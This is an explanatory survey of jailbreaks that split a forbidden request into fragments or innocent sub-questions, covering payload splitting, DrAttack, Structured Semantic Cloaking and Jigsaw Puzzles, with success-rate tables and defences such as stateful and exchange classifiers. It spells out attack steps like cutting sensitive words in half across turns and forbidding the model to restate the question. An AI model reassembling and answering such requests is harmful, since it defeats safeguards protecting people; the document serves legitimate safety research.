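# Jailbreak attacks that split a request into fragments or parts

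## What these attacks are and what they need

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained or configured it to refuse. In one family of jailbreaks, the attacker splits a forbidden request into pieces that each look harmless, and either the model or the attacker later puts the pieces back together. These attacks require no access to the model's internals and often little technical skill. Researchers have described versions of them since early 2023.

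### Refusal training and guardrails

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, which inevitably include harmful material (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*). A trained model can therefore contain knowledge that its developer does not want it to share. Developers respond with further training, usually called safety alignment, in which the model learns to refuse. One common method adds pairs of harmful questions and refusals to the training data (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024, *Jigsaw Puzzles*). The model can usually still do what it has learned to refuse, so *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes jailbreaks as attempts to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

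Many companies add guardrails, which are separate filters or classifiers that check a model's input or output. What a guardrail can catch depends on which text it receives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes three designs. An input classifier gets the user's prompt, an output classifier gets the model's reply without the prompt, and an exchange classifier gets the reply together with the conversation that led to it. Models that anyone can download often have no guardrail, because companies tend to attach one only when they deploy a model as a service. Yang and colleagues give Llama 3.1 70B as an example of a model that must rely mainly on its refusal training.

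### Gradients, text access and search

Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known early automated jailbreak, in the 2023 paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG adds a suffix, usually a gibberish string of characters, to a harmful question. It uses the weights of an open model (the numbers that make up the trained network) to choose characters that would make a compliant answer more likely. It calculates a gradient, which indicates which changes to the suffix are likely to help, then tries some of those changes, keeps the best one and repeats.

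GCG needs the weights of some model, though not necessarily of the model under attack. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes built on open models also worked on closed chatbots, including ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Later measurements put limits on this. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, tuned suffixes on the open model Vicuna and tried them elsewhere. Of the prompts that had already succeeded on Vicuna, 57% also worked on GPT-3.5, 4% on GPT-4 and none on two Claude models. (A judge, in this case another model, decided which replies counted as successes. Researchers call the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, that a judge counts as successful the attack success rate.)

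Someone with only a chat window cannot compute gradients, but ordinary users have still written jailbreaks by hand. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites a catalogue of these role-play and similar tricks. Researchers call an attack gradient-free, or black-box, when it does not use the model's weights, but they disagree about what else the attacker may see. Some interfaces return the probability of each word along with the text, and an attacker can learn a lot from those numbers. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) classifies such an attacker as black-box, while *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies the same attacker as white-box. *MEEA* (2025) has a grey-box class in between. For splitting attacks, the strictest definition is the useful one, in which the attacker sends text and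 receives only text back.

A gradient-free attack can still involve an enormous search. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, replaced GCG's gradient with random changes to the suffix and kept whichever change moved the output probabilities the right way. With the same budget of 250,000 evaluations on a Llama 2 model, the plain version of their search succeeded 42% of the time and GCG 45%, a difference within the margin of error. On that model, at least, the gradient seems to have contributed less than the sheer number of tries. (Chao and colleagues had measured only 2% for GCG on a Llama 2 model, with other requests and another judge, so success rates from separate papers rarely compare directly.)

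*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, describes an attack whose only feedback from each query is whether a guardrail flagged the message. The attack beat the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 after about 660,000 queries and those protecting GPT-5 after about 800,000. The queries cost only a few hundred dollars, but they set off a great many flags, and the team worked from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans.

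At the other end of the range, attacks use a second language model to write and revise the prompts. In PAIR (Chao and colleagues), an attacker model writes a prompt, receives the reply and a judge's verdict, and tries again, using up to 90 queries per request compared with roughly 256,000 for GCG. Its success rate was 88% on Vicuna but 4% on Llama 2, a more resistant model. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reported an average success rate of 89.8% on open models with ten queries per request, by giving the attacker model more detailed feedback from the judge.

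Search also matters for the common claim that an attack needs "no per-model tuning", meaning that an attacker can prepare it once and use it on different models without adjusting it. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes transfer between models from transfer between goals, in which the same method works for many different harmful requests. The attack of Davies and colleagues transfers between goals, since a prefix they tuned on one question also worked on other questions, but they ran the search separately against each company's classifier.

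In principle, the same splitting attack can be applied to any request and any model, because cutting up a sentence doesn't depend on either. Some versions also search for wording that works on the target model. *DrAttack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) swaps individual phrases for synonyms at random until the model complies, which takes about 15 queries. The term "gradient-free" describes what the attacker can observe, but not how many tries the attack needed or whether anyone tuned it to the model.

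### The sauce recipe

Suppose a shop has a chatbot on its website. The owner has put the house sauce recipe in the chatbot's instructions so that it can answer allergy questions, but has told it never to reveal the recipe. If a customer asks for the recipe outright, the chatbot refuses.

The customer could instead split that question into fragments, scatter them through one message, and ask the chatbot to join them and answer the result. The customer could also send the fragments one message at a time and ask for the answer at the end, the approach Yang and colleagues tested. Both are fragmentation attacks because the target model itself reassembles the question and answers it.

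In a decomposition attack, the target model answers separately permissible questions and the attacker combines the answers elsewhere. A customer who wants a shop's sauce recipe could do the same without ever asking for it. They might ask whether the sauce contains celery, whether it is suitable for vegans, and whether the vinegar lets it keep without a fridge. A helpful shop answers questions like these every day, and the customer can work out the recipe at home from the replies.

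Two questions sort these cases: who does the reassembly, and what text is available to a safeguard at any one moment.

| Form | Who reassembles | What a safeguard can check at one moment |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments in one prompt | The chatbot | All the scraps of the question together, in disguised form; afterwards, the recipe in the reply |
| Fragments over several turns | The chatbot | One scrap per message, unless the safeguard also gets the history; at the end, the recipe in the reply |
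| Separate questions | The customer | One ordinary question and its ordinary answer |

A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a session is one conversation with its own history. The middle row of the table depends on whether a safeguard is stateless, judging only the current request, or stateful, judging it together with earlier ones. A stateless input filter on the shop's website would receive one meaningless fragment at a time. The chatbot has access to the whole session, which it needs to join the fragments.

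In both fragmentation attacks, the chatbot's reply has to contain the recipe, so an output filter has a chance to catch it however well the customer disguised the question. Cunningham and colleagues found attackers trying to avoid this by combining fragmented requests with instructions to disguise the answer too. This was one reason the researchers built a classifier that checks the prompt and reply together.

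Decomposition gives the output filter much less evidence, because no single reply contains the recipe. The customer can also spread the questions over several sessions, so that even the complete history of one conversation holds only part of the pattern. A model can do the reassembly instead of a person. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, had a strong model solve the difficult but innocent parts of a task and a weaker, more compliant model do the rest.

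Jones and colleagues say that decomposition is not jailbreaking, since the attacker never gets around a refusal. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction more formally. In its account, a jailbreaker either obtains a forbidden output or fails, while someone who splits a question into innocent ones succeeds to the extent that the answers add to what they already knew. The shop's chatbot could therefore follow its instructions perfectly, never recite the recipe, and still reveal it. The owner could have it refuse questions about celery, but then it couldn't help customers with a celery allergy.

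If the strong model refuses one of the smaller questions, the attacker can apply an ordinary jailbreak to just that question. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found this combination of splitting and jailbreaking more effective than either method alone.

### Gradual steering

Some multi-turn attacks do not split the request. In Crescendo, Russinovich and colleagues' method, the attacker opens with a general question and escalates step by step, each time building on what the model has just written. Our customer might start with the history of barbecue, move on to what makes the shop's cooking distinctive, and then ask the chatbot for a little more detail on something it said about the sauce.

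Steering a conversation differs from fragmentation because there is no fixed question to cut up. Each message makes sense by itself, and the customer chooses the next one after reading the last reply. A customer who stops a fragmentation attack one message early has learned nothing about the sauce, but one who was steering may already know a good deal. Steering also differs from decomposition, because the customer is trying to get the forbidden answer from the chatbot itself. A real conversation can involve both, since someone may steer towards a subject and collect useful facts on the way.

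### Payload splitting and the trouble with "decomposition"

The idea of splitting a request into fragments comes from computer security. Malware authors had long broken a malicious program (the payload) into smaller parts, none of which would trigger a defence. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, noticed that models which follow instructions well can do some of what a simple program does: store text under a name, join pieces together, and carry out steps in order. A model with those abilities can also reassemble a payload.

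They tested this on OpenAI's models with 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product endorsements. OpenAI had three defences at the time: a filter on prompts, a filter on replies, and a model trained to give useless answers to malicious prompts. Payload splitting got past all three in 11 of the 12 scenarios (92%) where a plain request had failed. The sample was this small because plain requests had already succeeded for every scam and product endorsement and for most of the phishing. OpenAI later blocked many of the specific prompts, though modified versions still worked. The experiment showed that payload splitting could work with little effort, as each prompt took fewer than ten attempts to write, but it is weak evidence of how often the method would succeed against a better-defended system.

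The technique now has several names. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) lists "token smuggling" and "Fragmentation Concatenation Attack" as synonyms for payload splitting, and Cunningham and colleagues use the term "reconstruction attacks". The meaning of "payload splitting" has also broadened. In *Agentic AI Security* (2025), it includes fragments of an instruction scattered through a résumé, which take effect when an automated screening system summarises the document.

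"Decomposition" causes more confusion, because authors use it for attacks that work in different ways. Li and colleagues use it to mean breaking a request into phrases that the target model rebuilds from a single prompt, so their attack is a fragmentation attack. Glukhov and colleagues use it for innocent questions whose answers the attacker combines. *MEEA* uses "decomposing" a harmful objective to mean guiding a model gradually through a conversation, which is closer to steering. A success rate for a "decomposition attack" could therefore refer to any of these, and the quickest way to tell which is to check who puts the pieces together.

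## Fragments placed in a single prompt

An attacker who puts all the pieces of a forbidden request into one message must also give the model a way to join them. In a single reply, the model must recover each piece, put the pieces in order, understand the sentence they form and answer it. If the attack works, the reply is ordinary forbidden text, which an output filter could still catch.

### Labels in place of words

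The simplest design replaces the sensitive words with labels and defines the labels elsewhere in the prompt. In the version Glukhov and colleagues describe, the attacker cuts a word into short strings, assigns each string to a variable, and replaces the word with an expression made of those variables. A customer of the sauce shop would ask for "the A of B" and explain further down that A stands for the recipe and B for the house sauce.

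A person can write such a prompt by hand, without a helper model or automated search, as Kang and colleagues did in 2023. The target model can also look up a label easily. The weakness is that the prompt openly describes how to join the fragments. Li and colleagues argue that a model directly instructed to rebuild a request has to work out how the parts relate, which makes the meaning of the whole request easy for it to detect. They report that newer models readily resisted an earlier handmade attack that only strung pieces together.

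Labels still have some effect, though. Sun, Lam and colleagues (2026) found in *Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* that plain labels with plain definitions made models such as Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-72B less likely to open with a refusal.

### DrAttack: joining by analogy

Li and colleagues designed DrAttack to avoid the open instruction. A helper model, GPT-4, first parses the forbidden sentence into its grammatical parts, and a program merges neighbouring words into short phrases. GPT-4 then swaps some of the nouns and verbs to produce a harmless sentence with the same structure. The prompt shows the target model the harmless phrases, the sentence they make and an answer to that sentence. After that come the phrases of the forbidden request, and the target model carries on in the same way. (Researchers call this in-context learning: a model picks up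 a task from examples in its prompt, without further training.)

A question about the house sauce recipe has much the same grammar as one about the Leeds branch's opening hours, so an attacker could use the branch question as an example. The prompt would give the shop's chatbot the branch question in pieces, then the complete question with a helpful answer, and then the recipe question in pieces. It would contain no explicit instruction to assemble the recipe question, but the pattern implies one.

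The last step is a search for synonyms, which a language model suggests and a program tries out on the target model. Only this step searches for wording that suits a particular target. The parsing depends on the request alone, and the worked example uses the target model's answer to the harmless sentence but requires no search. When Li and colleagues tested the parts separately, splitting and rebuilding the request accounted for most of the attack's success, and the synonyms added a smaller improvement. An attacker could probably skip the search and succeed somewhat less often.

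Li and colleagues ran DrAttack on nine models from 2023, using the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a collection that Zou and colleagues had published with GCG. They compared it with six other attacks, including GCG and PAIR. On GPT-4, human judges counted 80% of DrAttack's attempts as successes, against 15% for the next best method, ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it inside another task. With a GPT model as judge, DrAttack's figure was 63%. By human judgement, DrAttack led ReNeLLM by only one point on the older of two Claude models (47% to 46%) and trailed GCG slightly on the smaller Llama 2 model (37% to 41%). On three OpenAI models from 2024, DrAttack succeeded between 70% and 77% of the time.

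The choice of requests mattered a great deal, as the human-judged results for GPT-4 show.

| Test set | DrAttack | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, first 100 requests | 80% | 6% |
| JailbreakBench, with a later version of GPT-4 | 75% | 52% |
| HarmBench, 10 long requests | 50% | 10% |
| MasterKey, about 50 requests | 24% | 4% |

The HarmBench requests were all longer than 20 words, and the MasterKey requests have a different sentence structure from AdvBench's. These differences may make the requests harder to split and rebuild, although ten requests are too few to be sure. Either way, the 80% figure is the most favourable of the four.

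The standard for success was also generous, because the volunteers judged whether a reply was harmful, not whether it answered the request, and one "yes" was enough. The paper gives two different human-judged success rates for Claude 2 on AdvBench, 26% and 64%. Li and colleagues report that an attack takes 15 queries, but the average query counts they compare across methods are for the smaller Vicuna model, on which DrAttack succeeded 98% of the time. The number of queries needed for a more resistant model could be quite different.

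The method failed on some requests. A single word can be so objectionable that the model refuses regardless of context, and some explicit phrases have no milder synonym. Splitting a sentence into phrases helps only if each phrase looks innocent on its own. If the owner of the sauce shop had made the chatbot refuse any prompt containing the word "recipe", DrAttack would have to replace that word with another.

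### Structured Semantic Cloaking: clues at a distance

Sun and colleagues combine fragmentation with two other techniques. One helper model rewrites the request as a longer scenario that sounds urgent and important. Another picks out the words that reveal the subject, which are replaced with labels. Each missing word appears elsewhere in the prompt in disguised form, with a hint for recovering it. The target model has to connect a label in the scenario with a distant clue, solve the clue, and apply the answer to the scenario.

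Our customer might send a long story about a wedding with a sick caterer and a hundred guests expecting lunch. The story would have gaps in place of the words "sauce" and "recipe", and the answers to small puzzles at the end would fill them.

The researchers tested 16 models on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench's JBB-Behaviors collection, and eight of those models on 200 requests from HarmBench. They compared their method with seven others, though not with DrAttack. They used a classifier trained for HarmBench to judge the replies.

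- On JBB-Behaviors the average success rate was 89.4%, against 79.7% for the best competitor, CodeChameleon, which disguises a request through a form of encryption.
- On HarmBench the averages were 94.1% and 81.7%.
- On GPT-5-mini, the most resistant model, the method succeeded 50% of the time and the best competitor, PAIR, 24%.

Two OpenAI reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B, account for more than two-thirds of the attack's average lead over CodeChameleon across 16 models on JBB-Behaviors. On most of the other models the two methods were within a few points of each other, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 CodeChameleon did better (76% against 63%).

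These figures also reflect the attack's urgent scenario and disguises, not just fragmentation. When Sun and colleagues removed only the scenario, a story about a wedding, success on GPT-5-mini fell from 52% (a figure from a separate comparison table) to 12%. On Llama 3.3 it fell from 94% to 77%, while on Qwen3-32B it rose from 95% to 100%. They did not test the scenario and disguises without the splitting. For GPT-5-mini at least, the scenario seems to matter more than the splitting.

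The method needs helper models but no search against the target, because it picks a disguise at random from a prepared pool. The success rate counts one reply per request, and Sun and colleagues give no number of queries. In that sense, the attack comes closer than DrAttack to needing no per-model tuning. But they found that few disguises worked well alone on any given model, and that models differed in which ones they resisted. An attacker who wanted the best result on a particular model would have to experiment.

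### Whole requests among harmless ones

Some single-prompt attacks look similar but leave the request in one piece. In *SequentialBreak* (Saiem, Shanto and colleagues, 2025), the attacker writes a series of harmless questions or tasks, rewords the forbidden request to fit in with them, and places it among them. The attacker relies on the surrounding material to get the request answered. The customer would send the shop a list of questions about parking, refunds and gift cards, with the recipe question among them.

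Saiem and colleagues tested six prepared formats on six models with the JBB-Behaviors requests. On GPT-4o, the formats succeeded between 84% and 99% of the time with a single query, compared with 35% to 81% for three other attacks. But they limited those attacks to a few queries each. PAIR was allowed at most 10, while its designers had allowed 90. On Llama 3, one format succeeded 99% of the time and another 35%, so an attacker who sends only one query still benefits from knowing which format suits the model.

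*Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (Tian and Tandon, 2026) gives a simple account of why adding harmless tasks to a harmful request might help it pass a filter. Suppose the filter estimates the probability that each task in a message is harmful, then averages the results. A request that scores 0.9975 alone gives the message a score of about 0.50 when combined with one harmless task, and about 0.25 with three. The arithmetic is correct, but a filter that works this way is a poor one. If it used the highest individual score instead, the extra tasks would make no difference, provided it could still recognise the reworded request. Even that filter would have difficulty detecting fragments, because no single line contains the request.

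In one experiment, a helper model combined each request with harmless tasks in a single message. The small open model Qwen3-4B complied with 3% of 100 requests when asked directly, and with 86% when the researchers also counted messages with one added task. However, they tried each direct request only once and the combined version 20 times, with new wording each time, so the increase reflects rewording and repeated attempts as well as the extra task. A version of the same model with different safety and instruction training complied with 35% under the same conditions.

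### Concealment and legibility

A fragmentation attack succeeds only if the safeguards miss the request and the model can still interpret it. Disguising the request more heavily makes it harder for both to recognize. If the customer replaces "recipe" with a label and defines it in the next line, the chatbot will easily work out the request, but so will a filter that reads the whole message. If the customer instead cuts both words into letters, disguises the letters and scatters them through the story about the wedding, a filter will probably find nothing wrong, but the chatbot might misread the request.

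More pieces also mean more chances for a mistake. Suppose the chatbot reads each piece correctly 95% of the time, and one error makes it misread the whole question. It then gets the question right about 90% of the time with two pieces and about 60% with ten. Real errors won't be so independent, and a chatbot can often guess a missing word from its neighbours, but accuracy still falls as the number of pieces grows.

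Sun and colleagues found both sides of this trade-off. On the concealment side, six guardrails that checked only the prompts flagged 0% to 39% of them, depending on the guardrail and the disguise, even without the urgent scenario. When the researchers used only their two easiest disguises, the attack's success rate fell from 86% to 10% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 94% to 59% on Llama 3.3, evidently because these models could recognize the request under a light disguise.

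Beyond a point, heavier disguises did not make the attack more successful. Some disguises in the pool were layered one on top of another, and models recovered the hidden words from these less often than from simpler ones. Removing the layered disguises made little difference to the success rate on most models, but raised it from 90% to 98% on GPT-4o mini. Phi-4 had particular difficulty with the clues. Given a disguised request for a hateful social media campaign, it filled the gaps with the wrong words and produced a campaign to encourage gardening among elderly and disabled people. Sun and colleagues suspect that the attack's relatively low success rate on Phi-4 reflects this kind of confusion rather than better safety training.

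The reply can drift from the original request even when a judge counts the attack as a success. In one of the paper's successful examples, the original request was for a blog post in favour of an atrocity. Given a reframed and fragmented version, GPT-5-mini returned a sober estimate of the economic damage such an event would do. The scenario may have contributed to this drift as much as the fragments did.

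Extra material might also weaken an attack when the request stays whole. Tian and Tandon scored how fully replies carried out the original request, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a Mistral model, the average fell from 0.23 for direct requests to 0.11 with one added task and 0.06 with five. They caution that these averages include failed attempts and so do not show that the successful answers got worse.

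Putting distance between fragments may hinder an attack less than disguising them does. In a related experiment in *Divide and Inject* (2026), researchers planted two halves of an instruction in separate documents that an AI agent would read, with filler text around them. The average success rate across seven models was 41% with the original amount of filler and 48% with twice as much. However, the researchers had tuned the fragments through repeated search, and results varied widely between models. GPT-5.1 followed the rebuilt instruction 56% of the time with less filler and 78% with more, while GPT-5.6-Luna never followed it.

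How much concealing a request degrades the answer also depends on how capable the model is. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that jailbreaks that got past refusal training tended to make models worse at answering. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss on more recent Claude models by applying 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its usual score, but Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum thinking effort, lost only 7.7%. Most of the 28 jailbreaks were ciphers and only a few split the question into scattered pieces, so the averages are indirect evidence about fragmentation. Still, decoding a cipher and reassembling a sentence place similar demands on a model, and Haiku failed to decode some ciphers that a stronger model could read.

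Zhu and colleagues found larger losses when a jailbreak added more text and when the questions needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40% on average.

Better comprehension can also work against the attacker, because a model that can solve the puzzle may recognise what the solution asks for. Sun and colleagues asked models to write out the rebuilt request before answering. The attack's success rate fell from 86% to 51% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 94% to 79% on Llama 3.3. Most of the other models answered about as often as before, even after writing out the forbidden question in full.

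## Fragments sent over several turns

If an attacker puts every fragment into one message, an input filter has all it needs to work out the request, even if the fragments are disguised. Sending one fragment per message avoids this, because the filter may not have the earlier messages that the chatbot always has.

### Notation for a conversation

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, describe each turn with a short formula:

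$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

Here $M$ is the target model, $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ is the model's reply, and $H_{t-1}$ is the history of all earlier messages and replies. Adding $q_t$ and $r_t$ to $H_{t-1}$ gives $H_t$. A chatbot usually has access to earlier turns only because the software resends the whole history with each new message.

In a single-prompt attack the history is empty, so $q_1$ has to contain the whole request in some form. In a conversation of $T$ turns, the last reply $r_T$ depends on both $q_T$ and $H_{T-1}$, so the request only has to be recoverable from the two together. When the sauce shop's customer sends the question in pieces and then asks for the answer, the reply contains the recipe even though the last message doesn't mention sauce.

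A stateless input filter $f$ computes $f(q_t)$ from the current message $q_t$ alone, so it can classify every message correctly and still miss the request that the messages form together. A stateful filter computes $f(q_t, H_{t-1})$, where $H_{t-1}$ is the earlier conversation, so it receives the same text as the chatbot.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) sets two conditions for a good set of fragments. No fragment may state the full request (local incompleteness), and together the fragments must preserve its objective (global sufficiency). The researchers scattered their fragments through long texts, but the conditions apply equally well to fragments sent over several turns. The conditions are fairly weak, because a set of fragments can meet both and still reveal what the request is for. Some fragments in the benchmark hinted at this, and a customer who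 sends the word "recipe" in its own message would reveal it.

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods, adds a function that extracts the attacker's final output from the conversation. This function matters mainly for decomposition attacks, where the attacker has to combine several replies. In a fragmentation attack, the output is just the last reply, $r_T$.

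### How Jigsaw Puzzles works

The main example of fragmentation over several turns is Jigsaw Puzzles, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2024. A helper model, GPT-4, first finds the words in a forbidden question that would violate GPT-4's own safety policy. The attacker separates those words from the rest of the sentence, and GPT-4 cuts each of them into two meaningless pieces. The attacker then sends the pieces one per turn, and the target model answers the whole question once it has them all. If "recipe" were the sensitive word in the sauce question, the chatbot would get half the word in one message and half in the next.

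The opening message explains this procedure and sets rules for the answer. The model must not write out the assembled question, and it must begin its reply in a prescribed way and go into detail. Yang and colleagues included the first rule because a written-out question becomes part of the model's context, where it might trigger a refusal. They intended the prescribed opening to help the reply get past output filters. Rules like these can work as a jailbreak without any fragments, which makes the results harder to interpret.

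Jigsaw Puzzles doesn't use the target model's replies in its preparation, and its opening message is essentially the same for every question and model, so it needs less tuning than DrAttack, which uses a synonym search.

### Results on five models from 2024

Yang and colleagues started with an existing set of 500 questions in ten categories. They dropped the categories for legal, medical and financial advice, then removed similar or unrealistic questions by hand, which left 189. They tried each question five times on each of five models, ran the whole experiment three times, and averaged the results. To judge the responses, they used Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe.

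| Model | Direct question, per attempt | Jigsaw Puzzles, per attempt | Jigsaw Puzzles, at least one success in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.04% | 52.70% | 84.83% |
| GPT-4o | 3.60% | 66.81% | 89.42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.95% | 86.63% | 95.77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.59% | 86.88% | 99.12% |
| GPT-4 | 0.85% | 93.65% | 99.65% |

The per-attempt rates average 77%, while the paper's headline figure of 93.76% is the average of the last column. Both are far above the rates for direct questions.

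Some questions were much harder to get answered than others. If every attempt on Gemini had the same 52.7% chance of success, five attempts would get answers to about 98% of the questions. The actual figure was 85%, so Gemini must have resisted a minority of questions fairly consistently. Success depended partly on the subject. Questions about writing malware were among the most successful on most models, but Gemini resisted them well. GPT-4 answered every attempt in the fraud category.

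### How much of this was the splitting?

Yang and colleagues ran a control to test whether the attack works because no single message contains the whole request. They sent the usual opening message, with all its rules, and then the entire question in the second message. If that explanation is right, the attack should fail under these conditions.

Without splitting the question, the attack succeeded only 6.56% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 66.81% for the full attack. On GPT-4, the unsplit version succeeded 91.64% of the time. Splitting the question added only two percentage points there, so fragmentation contributed almost nothing to the highest score in the experiment. The unsplit version's success on GPT-4 also can't have depended on hiding the question from an input filter, since the second message stated the question in full.

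The researchers also ran the reverse test, keeping the fragments but removing most of the rules, which left little more than a request for a detailed answer. The next table compares both tests with the full attack. All rates are per attempt.

| Model | Full rules, question left whole | Few rules, question split | Full rules, question split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.81% | 1.80% | 52.70% |
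| GPT-4o | 6.56% | 49.95% | 66.81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.62% | 57.99% | 86.63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.73% | 43.92% | 86.88% |
| GPT-4 | 91.64% | 20.85% | 93.65% |

Splitting the question was enough to get an answer from GPT-4o half the time, and the rules barely helped unless the question was split. On GPT-4, by contrast, the rules accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. Splitting without the rules almost never worked on Gemini either, though the rules alone were much less effective there than on GPT-4. The attack needed both to work on Llama, while either one alone worked about 60% of the time on GPT-4o mini.

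"Jigsaw Puzzles" combines two attacks in one conversation, and which of them matters depends on the model. It outperformed PAIR and PAP (a method that rewrites requests persuasively) in the paper's comparison, but that comparison tested only GPT-4, so it provides very little evidence about the value of splitting a question.

The control still takes two turns, with the rules in one message and the question in the next, so it doesn't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of agreeing to them before the question arrives.

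### Where to cut

Whether the attacker split the question mattered more than how they split it, at least on the models where splitting had an effect. On GPT-4o, separating the sensitive words but leaving them intact succeeded 54.74% of the time, and cutting them in two raised this to 66.81%. Cutting the words added seven or eight points on Gemini and Llama. When attempts with intact words failed, one of those words had often triggered the refusal.

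The researchers also tried cutting words at the boundaries of each model's tokens, the chunks of text it processes as units. The results were within two points of the standard method's on every model except Gemini, where they were about three points lower. Exactly where the words are cut therefore seems fairly unimportant.

Sending the question one word at a time worked less well. This leaves the sensitive words intact and makes the conversation longer, and the models sometimes answered only part of the question or failed to join the pieces. On Gemini the success rate fell to 28.22%, below the 37.81% for unsplit questions.

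### Recognising the question

A model that can assemble the question can also recognise it as harmful. When Yang and colleagues removed the rule against writing out the question, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o dropped from 66.81% to 32.38%, apparently because the written question triggered refusals that the fragments had not. Sun and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked models to write out a disguised request before answering it.

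Gemini's rate also fell sharply, to 28.89%, but GPT-4's and Llama's hardly changed. Those two models tended not to write out the question even when the rules allowed it, because they went straight to the prescribed opening. (One result doesn't fit neatly. GPT-4o did better, at 49.95%, when the researchers removed this rule and most of the others together, and the paper gives no reason for the difference.)

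GPT-4o sometimes refused even earlier, after the last fragment but before the researchers had asked for an answer, so it must have combined the fragments without being told to. The researchers then replaced the refusal in the conversation history $H_{T-1}$ with a neutral reply and continued, so that GPT-4o produced $r_T$ from a history without the refusal. This raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o to 86.28% but changed the rate by about two points or less on the other four models.

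Early refusals therefore account for at least 19 of the 33 percentage points by which the original attack fell short on GPT-4o. They also affect the attack's practical reach, because ordinary chat users can't rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies, but developers building on a model can often supply the conversation history themselves.

### Failing to rebuild the question

Against GPT-4o mini, splitting the sensitive words in two raised the attack's success rate per attempt slightly, from 84.66% to 86.63%, but lowered the share of questions with at least one success in five attempts from 97.88% to 95.77%. Yang and colleagues found that in failed attempts, the model had often put the pieces together wrongly and answered a different question rather than refusing.

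Reassembling the question is hard because the model has to find the pieces among its own acknowledgements and tell half-words from whole words. It also has to do this without writing anything down, because the rules forbid it to state the question. When the researchers lifted that rule, the success rate rose by about two points on GPT-4o mini but halved on GPT-4o. For GPT-4o mini, the weaker model, the benefit of writing the question out apparently outweighed the extra risk of a refusal.

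Stronger models can also lose track of information that arrives in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) measured this by giving models the instructions for harmless tasks a bit at a time. Performance fell by 30% to 40% on average, and models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 lost about as much as small ones like Phi-4. Models did much better when they received the same pieces together in one message, so the drop came mainly from spreading the pieces over several turns. Extra reasoning time didn't solve the problem.

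Those tasks are not a close match for Jigsaw Puzzles, in which the model only has to acknowledge each piece and wait. Model strength seemed to matter for joining letters into a word but not for keeping track of a growing list of requirements, possibly because these are different skills. But the finding suggests that each additional turn puts the attacker at some disadvantage, even against a capable model.

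Botched reassembly also makes the success rates less reliable. Yang and colleagues checked Llama Guard 3 on 500 replies against a stricter standard, which counted a reply as harmful only if both one of the researchers and a GPT-4 judge classified it that way. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.747 overall and 0.830 for GPT-4o, but only 0.551 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers attribute the low figure to GPT-4o mini sometimes answering only part of the question, which Llama Guard 3 counted as a success. The true success rate against that model is therefore probably lower than 86.63%.

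Agreement was also fairly low for GPT-4, with a kappa of 0.627. This is less of a concern because nearly all of GPT-4's replies belonged to one category, and kappa tends to be low in such cases.

### Newer models

All of these figures come from models that are now old. Yang and colleagues presented a later version of the paper in 2025 at COLM, a conference on language models, but it covers the same five models. No one seems to have published a replication of Jigsaw Puzzles on newer models, so the evidence about current models comes from related attacks.

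In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published jailbreaks into working code, then ran them all on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. Their average success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on GPT-5.1. Jigsaw Puzzles was not among the 30, but 11 of them disguise a request in a single turn and have the model recover it. These 11 averaged 26.0% on GPT-5.1.

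That average covers differences as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Of the 11 attacks, AIM never succeeded on GPT-5.1, while a version of JAIL-CON succeeded 94% of the time. The same version of JAIL-CON never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B, which resisted most of the attacks, but Mousetrap succeeded on that model 82% of the time. How well a model resists one kind of disguise is evidently a poor predictor of how well it will resist another.

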